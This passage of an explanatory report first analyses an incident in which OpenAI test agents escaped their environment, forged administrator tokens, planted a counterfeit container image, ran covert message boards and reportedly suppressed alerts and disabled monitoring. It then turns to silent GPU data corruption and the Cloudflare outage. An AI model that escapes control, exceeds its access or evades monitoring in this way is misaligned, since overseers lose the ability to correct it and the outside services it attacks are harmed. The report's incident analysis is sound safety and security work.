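The way the cases were described probably made this worse. Responders described the 27 June case as an odd test run and the 5 July case as a server with a security hole. Both descriptions were accurate, but closing the hole did not stop the agents from looking for another. A record linking the two alerts, like the provenance graphs described earlier, would have shown that both involved the same test and the same server. Neither alert pointed to a victim outside OpenAI, so nobody had a reason to contact one.

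OpenAI is the only source for this explanation. The terms of METR and Redwood's investigation excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so Wijk and colleagues did not examine why the company missed the connection.

### The replaced image that apparently never ran

From 9 July the agents tried to plant a program in OpenAI's test system. They prepared a container image and tricked Artifactory into storing it under the name of a trusted image that OpenAI's tests used from the CyberGym benchmark. If a test had requested the trusted image, it could have received and run the agents' version. OpenAI confirmed that the replacement was in the cache but found no evidence that any other workload downloaded or ran it.

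That finding is reliable only if the logs cover every download from the time the real image was replaced until the fake was removed, and record the hash of each image. An entry with only the name would look the same for both images. Servers often keep local copies of images and start them again without a new download, so the investigators also need records of program starts on each server.

These logs are also reliable only if the agents could not edit them. The agents stole an administrator's signing key for Artifactory on 13 July and had administrator access again on 19 July, so records kept only on that server would be weak evidence. The absence of an alarm is not enough either. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to California, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company could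 suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

A short calculation shows how much the quality of the logs matters. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that the image ran somewhere, and c the chance that the logs would have recorded it. If the logs contain no trace, the probability that it ran anyway is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 20%. If c is 95%, meaning the logs would have recorded 95% of such runs, finding nothing in the logs lowers the probability to about 1%. If c is 50%, the probability falls only to 11%, and with no relevant logs it stays at 20%. An investigator can estimate c by downloading a harmless test image several times and checking what fraction of the downloads appear in the log.

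OpenAI does not name the logs it searched, so outsiders cannot estimate c. But some separate evidence supports OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues read about what seems to be the same project in the agents' messages. Some agents volunteered to crash their own test targets to see whether Artifactory would load the replacement, although this would probably make them fail their own tests. Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed, and an agent that had managed it would probably have told the others, who were all waiting for the result. This evidence does not depend on Artifactory's download log, but it covers only the days up to 13 July.

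### A key left in the cache

The alarm of 19 July had a different cause. In a new test, agents running another unreleased model looked through parts of the Artifactory cache that anyone on the network could read without a password. They found an encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging access tokens, all left there by earlier agents. The new agents used these to forge an administrator's token, which Artifactory accepted.

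Losing a signing key is more dangerous than losing a password. The server accepts any token signed with the key, so whoever holds it can keep making new ones. The new agents therefore did not need a hidden program on the server to keep their access. Revoking old tokens or deleting suspicious accounts does not end such access. The owner has to replace the key and confirm that the server rejects a token signed with the old one.

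OpenAI's clean-up of 5 July probably did not overlook this key, because the only signing-key theft that OpenAI dates took place on 13 July. Between the 13th and the 19th, nobody at OpenAI knew that anything needed cleaning up. Most of the agents' runs had ended, and Hugging Face had closed its systems to them. Everything needed to take over the Artifactory server was still in its cache, though the server may have looked inactive. The agents that found this material came from a different model and did not have to repeat the original break-in.

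Searching for such leftovers and deleting them is unreliable. The part of the cache with the main message board held about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues worked with the 1.2 million that followed the agents' naming convention for messages. Most of those were encoded fragments of about 6,000 files, each split over hundreds or thousands of entries. If the agents stored a key that way, a search for its text would not find it. Deleting every copy in the cache would not have been enough, because agents had also sent an Artifactory signing key to an outside site.

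On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and six running programs that the agents had created, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had served as message boards. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. Rebuilding is safer than searching for what the agents left behind because it does not depend on finding everything, as long as the new system does not reuse the old keys or cache.

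By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported the shutdown of everything running on the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion or on its close relatives. But the list of things to switch off was incomplete, and on 29 July they found another version still running.

The model may also have learned to build message boards during training, in which case clearing the servers could not remove what it had learned. OpenAI notes that it trained the model during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use. After the clean-up of 5 July, agents running the model built a new board by a different method, writing messages into folder names. OpenAI has since stopped all use of the model and locked away its weights.

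### Three accounts and three sets of interests

The accounts of the incident are less independent than Breached.company claims. It counts four independent accounts, including one by JFrog, and finds that they corroborate one another. But METR and Redwood got their transcripts and messages from OpenAI, and OpenAI used their findings in its own report. Of the three main accounts, only Hugging Face's relies mostly on evidence that OpenAI did not supply.

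| Author | Main evidence | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents' logs from the outside server, and its own records | Wants users to trust the site, and promotes open models like the one it used |
| OpenAI | Its own servers and the agents' transcripts | Faces legal claims, and wants to show that it has the problem under control |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Need AI companies to let them in again |

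METR took no money for the work but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They also admit that some decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. Few investigators are so open about their incentives, but the admission still matters in judging the report.

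The accounts of August corrected several things that people had believed in July:

- **One agent or many.** Hugging Face's timeline speaks of "the agent". Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Many of them worked through the same outside server, so they may have been hard to tell apart from Hugging Face's side.
- **Which model.** On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open one. About 95% of the agents ran OpenAI's unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.
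- **The motive.** Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked.

Hugging Face itself had already corrected the duration. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, while the activity inside Hugging Face was shorter. Early reports of a weekend attack were therefore roughly right about the break-in, which ran from Saturday to Monday, but left out the preparations.

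Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence of motive, because they could read the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, and the five datasets did seem to contain test material. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task in the test. They did not use it, because they believed the scorer would check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the cheat would have worked. The agents' decision not to use it makes a simple theft of answers a less likely motive. The transcripts are still imperfect evidence, since language models did most of the reading.

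### What the lawsuit adds

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the main development since October. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out. The allegation challenges the part of OpenAI's account that METR and Redwood did not examine. OpenAI replied that it had made a transparent effort to understand the problem and that every major AI company has seen similar behaviour.

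Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld evidence. According to the complaint, as quoted in Smalley's (2026) *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the material OpenAI handed over included public information, blog posts and redacted messages. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

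One of the alleged incidents resembles the alert of 27 June. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stopped it.

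## Chips that compute wrongly without an alarm

A faulty chip can damage an AI system even when there is no intruder and no bug in the code. Most faulty chips are easy to notice because they crash or fail to start, but a few keep running and occasionally give a wrong result without raising an alarm. Engineers call this silent data corruption. When thousands of chips train one model together, one such chip can spoil the work of all the others.

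### Why memory checks miss it

Servers protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). The hardware stores a few extra bits with each piece of data and uses them to check the data when reading it back. Common codes can repair one flipped bit and detect two. But they protect a number only while it is in memory. If a processor multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory stores 13 with check bits that match 13, so every later check passes.

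Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. The GPUs' clock speeds, temperatures and status registers looked the same as those of healthy ones, and their ECC error counts were unrelated to the wrong results. A second team with ByteDance engineers, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found a GPU on which ECC did not detect a flipped bit in a stored number, the kind of error it is designed to catch.

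Testing new chips misses many of these faults because they appear only as the chips age. Only 25% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

### One flipped bit

The harm depends heavily on which bit is wrong. A number in bf16, the 16-bit format that Claude's servers also use, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If e and f are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers, the value is normally

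± 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128).

For 0.5, e is 126 and f is 0. The table shows what one flip does to it.

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

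The change to 0.504 is about the size of an ordinary rounding error, whereas 1.7 × 10^38 is about half the largest number the format can hold. If the original number had been 1.5, flipping the highest exponent bit would have produced NaN ("not a number"), a special value that makes any sum containing it NaN too.

### From one chip to every copy of the model

In large training runs, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different examples. Each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each weight. The groups then exchange their gradients, and all of them apply the average:

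g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model should each report a gradient of 0.5 for a certain weight. If one faulty chip reports 0.504, the average rises by 0.000004. If it reports 1.7 × 10^38, the average becomes about 1.7 × 10^35, and every copy makes the same absurd change to the weight. If it reports NaN, every copy gets NaN.

The copies of the model stay identical to one another, so comparing their weights doesn't reveal the error. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and other training state. Restarting from a corrupted checkpoint brings the error back.

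Engineers can limit gradients to a fixed range, which stops extreme values but not wrong values within the normal range. Meta (2025) warns that these can make training seem to progress without real improvement, and that the effects may take weeks or months to notice.

The size of the first error does not reliably predict the final harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied faults in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused a brief spike in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and others changed the weights permanently. Repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update repaired much of the harm.

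*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used machines with real defects. Most models fine-tuned on them performed about as well as one fine-tuned on a healthy machine, but some machines caused spikes in the loss and, in some cases, ruined the weights.

Such spikes look like software bugs. Zheng and colleagues describe a job that ByteDance's engineers started ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps, and stayed normal in the other four. In another case, a chip miscounted some tokens, and the program later crashed at a correct line of code.

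Rare faults take the most computing to find. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects one training step in 10,000 can spoil ten or more checkpoints. Finding the faulty chip by rerunning the job could take nearly three times as much computing as the whole training run.

### A wrong weight in a running service

A provider loads a model's weights into GPU memory once and uses them for many requests. If a bit flips in one weight, that copy of the model uses the wrong number for every later request until the software reloads the weights. Checking the file on disk would not reveal the change, because the file still matches its published hash. Hashing the weights in memory would reveal it, but would not reveal a defective multiplier, which leaves the weights intact and may give wrong results only for certain numbers.

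*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates damaged weights by comparing the model's outputs and internal activity with those of a clean copy. The paper notes that an attacker can also flip bits on purpose with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing their neighbours. The operator therefore cannot tell from a changed bit alone whether the cause was a fault or a compromise.

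### How often it happens

Large companies first described the problem in ordinary processors. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google had found a few faulty cores (a processor's independent computing units) per several thousand machines. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* picked out a core that encrypted data wrongly but made the matching mistake when decrypting, so the data came back intact on that core but as gibberish on any other. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that sometimes computed a file's size as zero, so the software skipped the file and a database lost data.

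*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gave some of the first detailed figures on failures in AI training. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. In 54 days the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, and hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected stops. Meta attributed six of the unexpected stops (1.4%) to silent data corruption. Zheng and colleagues cite this report for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 stops, including the planned ones.

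The count of six is probably too low, because it includes only interruptions and would miss corruption that never stopped the job. Lei and colleagues checked for wrong results directly, using a detection program that ran during ByteDance's training jobs. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 3.5 million in Meta's run. At ByteDance's rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. *TrainSDC* cites a similar estimate from Google's Gemini team of an incident every one to two weeks, although Google trains on different chips. The true rate at ByteDance may be higher, because the program checked only a sample of some operations.

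All 18 incidents at ByteDance came from lasting defects. Removing the bad GPUs helped, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second. Meta reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, whereas engineers used to expect about one per million from bits flipped by causes such as cosmic rays.

### Agents on a damaged model

Earlier studies of hardware faults in language models mostly examined only the model's answers. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of them. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested resilience to transient hardware faults. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that random bit flips could make answers much worse, particularly on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of errors in different bits, parts of the model and stages of inference.

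Rubey and colleagues studied what happens when the faulty model is an agent, which can see the result of a bad action and try again. Before each faulty run, they picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits. The weight stayed wrong for the whole run, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally. They chose two flips because ECC in modern GPUs can correct only one. However, many such codes can still detect two flips and raise an alarm, so this damage might not go unnoticed on a well-protected server.

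The experiments tested three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters on 218 tasks, in more than 2,400 clean runs and 4,300 faulty ones. The tasks came from three benchmarks. HomeBench has the model control a smart home, AgentDojo has agents use tools while attackers try to mislead them, and Agentic Misalignment tests whether agents choose harmful actions.

Only AgentDojo gave agents several turns in which to recover. Rubey and colleagues counted two kinds of error there: "token storms", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit, and malformed tool calls, in which the agent requests an action in a form the tool cannot accept.

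| Model | Tasks completed, clean → faulty | Token storms | Malformed calls | Completed despite a malformed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56.0% → 52.3% | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.0% → 57.0% | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 32.0% → 28.4% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

No agent recovered from a token storm, because the test ended the run when the agent took no valid action. After a malformed call, some agents noticed that nothing had changed or checked the call against the tool's instructions, and then sent a correct call.

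The recovery figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Rubey and colleagues do not report how many malformed calls the undamaged models made. Qwen3.8 completed more tasks with faults than without, so the faults probably did not cause most of its malformed calls. Rubey and colleagues also describe the 61.4% as both a share of runs and a share of tool calls. It cannot be a share of runs, because then at least 45% of runs would have failed, and only 43% did.

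On HomeBench, Qwen3.6 gave a wrong result in 28.6% of faulty runs and 24.4% of clean ones, so the fault added about four wrong results per 100 runs. Some wrong actions were fluent and valid in form. For example, one agent misread a number, and another changed a transaction without good reason. These errors are the hardest to notice, but the paper gives examples without counting them.

The higher running costs that Rubey and colleagues attribute to agents' recovery seem to come mostly from token storms. Faulty runs of Qwen3.6 produced 38% more output tokens. Runs with token storms accounted for 96% of that increase, and in AgentDojo no agent recovered from a token storm.

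A single damaged weight can also weaken an agent's security without making it worse at its ordinary tasks. On average, the faults barely changed how often Qwen3.6 followed instructions that attackers had hidden in the text it read. But Rubey and colleagues picked one fault that had made an attack succeed and reran all the AgentDojo tasks with it. The attackers' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in the tasks involving the messaging program Slack. The agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks with the fault than without it, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the damage.

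### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and the result can be checked with little extra computation. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C should have the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
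2. Multiply A by these sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. Add up each row of C: 19 + 22 = 41, and 43 + 50 = 93.

If the chip had computed 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97, and the mismatch would show which row was wrong. In general, (AB)1 = A(B1), where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications by the usual method, and the check adds only n² more.

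With bf16, rounding makes the two sums differ even on a healthy chip. The GPU adds up the products at 32 bits before rounding the result, so Lei and colleagues compute the checksum from those more precise numbers. When they used the rounded results instead, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger before they could detect it as reliably. They report a fault only if repeating the suspicious calculation confirms it.

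The check also misses errors that cancel out within a row, and wrong inputs. For example, if a bit has already flipped in a weight in B, both sums use the wrong weight and still match. The check also does not cover a model's other operations. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the first error appeared in ordinary matrix multiplication on only 17% of the GPUs.

### Computing the same thing twice

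Repeating every calculation would roughly double the computation needed for training. But training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, so Lei and colleagues compare short fingerprints of the two versions. These comparisons found 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and the warnings based on them found six. Together, the fingerprints and checksums slowed training by at most 2.6% in tests and by 0.86% in production, where ByteDance checked fewer operations. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, also uses these repeated calculations to check for errors.

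A chip that makes the same mistake both times passes this test, as Google's encrypting core would have. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeat the work on different chips. After a crash or a suspicious spike, their program splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes of the intermediate results. The program slows training by less than 4%, and the job can resume on healthy machines within an hour. As in Cankaya's exact replay, engineers first have to remove every harmless source of difference, such as changes in the order of addition.

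The program detected every confirmed defective GPU in the test, but a defective GPU that nobody had confirmed would not have counted as a miss. It detected 91% of artificial faults. It starts only after someone notices a problem, and it can detect the fault only if the error happens again during the replay. If a fault affects one step in 10,000, replaying 100 steps has about a 1% chance of reproducing it.

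### Testing the chips

Operators can also run calculations with known answers on each chip. Meta tests its whole fleet this way every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. It also runs shorter tests alongside normal work, and these cover the fleet in days. At a 60-day interval, even a perfect maintenance test would leave a new fault undetected for 30 days on average, more than half the length of the Llama 3 run that Meta reported on.

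Real tests often miss faulty chips, because many faults appear only with certain operations and numbers. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a test of ten runs would miss the fault about 82% of the time. The manufacturer's own tests, which take hours, detected two of eight faulty machines. This result somewhat understates how well the tests work, since all eight machines had passed an earlier screening. However, Zheng and colleagues also found that standard tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs.

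A chip that passes its tests may still fail in the future. One ByteDance GPU failed a memory test, passed every test after a restart, and was corrupting data again a month later.

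## One bad file across a shared network: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a configuration file at the internet company Cloudflare grew too large, and for about three hours many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or X. Cloudflare provides security and other services for about a fifth of all websites, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025). MPR News' *Cloudflare resolves outage that impacted thousands, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025) explains that a visitor's computer connects to a nearby Cloudflare server instead of directly to the website. If that server fails, the website can be unreachable even while it is running normally.

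### From a permission change to an error page

The best account is by Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, which he published the same day. The file belonged to Bot Management, a machine-learning model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. The model bases its score on traits of the request called features, and the file lists the features it uses. Cloudflare made a new file every five minutes and sent it to all its servers, so that the model could keep up with new bots. The failure had five steps:

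1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions on the group of databases that produces the file. Users could now see descriptions of some underlying tables that had been hidden from view.
2. The program that makes the file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying the database. Where the new permissions applied, the answer listed columns more than once.
3. The program wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features.
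4. The proxy, the software that handles every request, had memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the bad file had more than 200.
5. The newer version of the proxy had no way to handle this error, so it crashed and visitors got an error page.

Prince says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, well under the limit of 200. To exceed the limit, the number of features must have more than tripled. He does not give the exact size of the bad file.

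The older version of the proxy, which some customers still used, did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked many real people. Websites that did not use the scores were unaffected.

The first errors appeared at 11:20 or 11:28 (Prince gives both times). Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later, by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Axios (2025) also reports an outage of about three hours, but Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, says two hours and ten minutes and does not explain the difference.

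Semafor names Claude and ChatGPT among the services that failed, and BBC's *Cloudflare outage takes down X and ChatGPT* confirms the ChatGPT failure and adds X. Bloomberg Government's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) adds a public transport company, and OPB's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025) adds Shopify, Dropbox and Coinbase. The evidence for Character AI is weaker, because The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) took it from Downdetector, which collects users' complaints. Axios reports that Downdetector also had trouble.

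### Fault or attack?

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. The new permissions were reaching the databases gradually, and a new file was bad only if the database that answered the query already had them. Each file quickly replaced the previous one across the network, so a good file restored service and a bad one broke it again. Eventually every new file was bad and the network stayed down.

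An internal error rarely repairs itself like this, but an attacker can start and stop at will. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although another company hosts it. Prince says this was a coincidence. The engineers worried that this was another of the recent Aisuru attacks, which overwhelm a service with huge amounts of traffic. According to the BBC, Cloudflare told the public that it had seen "a spike in unusual traffic".

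Some of the evidence available in the first hour suggested that a flood of traffic was not the cause. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from outside, saw HTTP 500 responses. A server sends these when it has received a request but failed to process it. In a flood, we would expect many connections to time out instead. A rise in traffic could be a cause of the errors or a result of them, because people and programs retry failed requests. Engineers need to check whether the traffic rose before or after the errors.

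The difference between the two proxies was another clue, because a flood of traffic would have been unlikely to cause crashes on the new version and zero scores on the old one.

The timing of the failures and recoveries could also have helped the engineers find the cause. Suppose the network fails or recovers six times, and each of the last five changes falls within 30 seconds of a multiple of five minutes after the first. If the changes came at random times, the probability of this would be (60/300)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so the engineers could look for a job that runs every five minutes.

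None of these clues rules out an intruder who altered a file. To rule that out, investigators have to trace the file back to the query and the permission change, as in a provenance graph, and confirm that an authorised employee made the change. A search limited to recent changes in the proxy would have missed the cause, which was in a database.

The engineers spent the first hour and a half on Workers KV, a data-storage service that showed the earliest symptoms. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was responsible. At 14:24 they stopped production of new files, and switching to an older file restored most services within minutes.

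### Common causes and cascades

The outage on 18 November involved both a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail together because they share one dependency, and a cascade, in which one part's failure causes the next to fail.

| What happened | Type |
|---|---|
| The same file broke proxies all over the world | Common cause |
| The proxy's failure broke Workers KV, which broke Access, a login service | Cascade |
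| The failure of Turnstile, a test for human visitors, kept customers from logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard | Cascade |
| ChatGPT, Claude and X failed because all three used Cloudflare | Common cause |
| After the repair, a backlog of logins and repeated attempts overloaded the dashboard | Cascade |
| The status page went down | Neither, if Prince is right |

The distinction matters because cutting a connection can stop a cascade. At about 13:05, engineers let Workers KV bypass the main proxy, and errors in Workers KV and Access fell even though the main proxy was still broken. Disconnecting the proxies from one another would not have helped, because each had its own copy of the bad file.

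The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was closer to a pure common-cause failure. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the kernel of its customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released a routine data file for Windows at 04:09 UTC. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required Falcon to read a 21st value from a list that had only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Earlier tests had accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed to read it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems kept restarting, and The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that hospitals cancelled appointments. Linux and Mac computers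 did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes. Cloudflare could replace its bad file centrally, but a computer that crashes whenever it starts can't easily download a correction. CrowdStrike took ten days to get about 99% of its customers' Windows machines back online.

### When two networks depend on each other

Cloudflare also had circular dependencies. Its engineers needed internal tools to repair the network, but some of those tools relied on the network. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, whose final version appeared in 2010, studied an extreme form of this problem. Their model can be described with power stations and the computers that control them:

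1. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. The stations are also linked to one another at random, and so are the computers.
2. A random share of the stations fails, and their computers fail with them.
3. Any station that is no longer connected to the largest remaining group of stations fails, along with its computer.
4. Any computer that is no longer connected to the largest remaining group of computers fails, along with its station.
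5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nothing more fails.

Let p be the share of stations that survive step 2, k the average number of links per node within each network, and S the share still working at the end. For a single network without partners,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

For the pair,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

The term in brackets is the probability that a node is linked to the working group. In the pair, a station and its computer must both be linked to their own groups, so the term is squared. The table shows the solutions for an average of four links per node.

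| Left after the first failure | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its nodes have failed. The pair loses everything between the last two rows. In general, the pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k (the abstract misprints the number as 2.445), while the limit for a single network is 1/k.

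Networks with a few highly connected hubs usually withstand random failures well, but Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for interdependent networks, where a hub can depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites later work by the same group showing that weaker coupling between the networks can make the collapse gradual again.

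The assumption of mutual dependence fits Cloudflare's internal tools but not most of its customers. X needs Cloudflare, but Cloudflare can run without X, so X's failure doesn't cause further failures at Cloudflare. The dependence isn't one-to-one either, because a huge number of websites rely on Cloudflare. And a website only needs a working path to its visitors and suppliers, not a connection to most other websites.

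The model also starts with random, independent failures, whereas the bad file reached all of Cloudflare's servers. It doesn't include partial failures, such as the old proxy's zero scores, or overload, such as the backlog of logins. The shared file is enough to explain why the November outage was abrupt. The theory is more useful as an argument for removing circular dependencies.

### Rolling out files in stages

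Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, and it made the permission change gradually too. But it sent configuration to the whole network within seconds, including the faulty files that the permission change caused.

Staging would probably have worked well here. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Prince's timeline. If each file had gone to only 1% of the servers for the first five minutes, the test could have stopped a bad file before it reached the rest. A crash shows up after a few requests, unlike the small drops in quality that made Anthropic's model changes hard to check. But the old proxy's zero scores produced no error messages, so the monitoring would have to cover the scores as well.

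Releasing each file in four five-minute stages would delay it by 15 minutes on the last servers, giving new bots that much longer to get through. Cloudflare now says that near-instant deployment is rarely necessary.

Emergency controls are harder to roll out gradually because they are meant to act quickly. On 5 December 2025, before the new safeguards were ready, Cloudflare had another outage (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually rolling out a security change when they noticed an internal testing tool did not support it. They switched the tool off through the system that updates all servers within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the old proxy for years, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes. The new proxy, which had crashed in November, was unaffected.

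### Checking the file and keeping the old one

The proxy checked the number of features in November, but then it crashed. The program that publishes the file could have made the same check earlier and blocked any file with duplicate features or more than 200 features. Such checks need little computing, though someone has to update the limits as the model grows. A check can also contain the same mistake it is meant to catch. CrowdStrike's validation program approved the bad file because it was built on the same wrong assumption, that there would be 21 values.

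The best remedy for this outage would have been for the proxy to keep using the last good file. Cloudflare would have lost only the latest adjustments to its bot detection. This method works even if nobody has foreseen what is wrong with the new file, as long as the proxy can detect that the file is unusable. The old file could stay in use for days without anyone noticing, so the proxy also has to raise an alarm.

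If there is no old file, the proxy must either let requests through unscored or block them. Letting them through is sensible for bot detection, where the worst result is some unwanted traffic. It would be dangerous for Access, which controls who can enter companies' internal systems. During the outage, Access turned away people it could not identify, which was inconvenient but safe.

In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. The company says most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, and servers fall back on old files where possible. It also says engineers have backup ways into 18 key services, and that more than 200 of them practised using these in April.

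### A second provider

A website can also protect itself by paying a second company to do the same job as Cloudflare. If each provider is down 0.1% of the time (almost nine hours a year), their failures are independent, and the website can switch between them instantly, provider outages would take the website offline for only about 32 seconds a year.

It is hard to check from outside whether two services are independent. The travel company might use OpenAI's models and keep Anthropic's as a backup, but on 18 November ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable because they relied on Cloudflare. MPR News notes that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds also had outages the month before, Microsoft's because of a configuration change.

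The website's owner also has to keep the security rules at both providers up to date and practise switching. Improvised changes during an outage can leave new weaknesses. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone plans to undo them. On 18 November, some customers could not switch because they first had to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, and the login page needed Turnstile.

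## Ordinary mistakes passed between language-model agents

The bad file at Cloudflare made servers crash, so engineers knew within minutes that something was wrong. A language-model agent that receives a false statement usually keeps working. Suppose the travel company splits its assistant into three agents. The first reads the airline's fare rules and wrongly reports that changes are free until June. The second uses that report to calculate a change fee of zero, and the third writes to the customer. The arithmetic is correct, but the email promises a free change that the airline will refuse.

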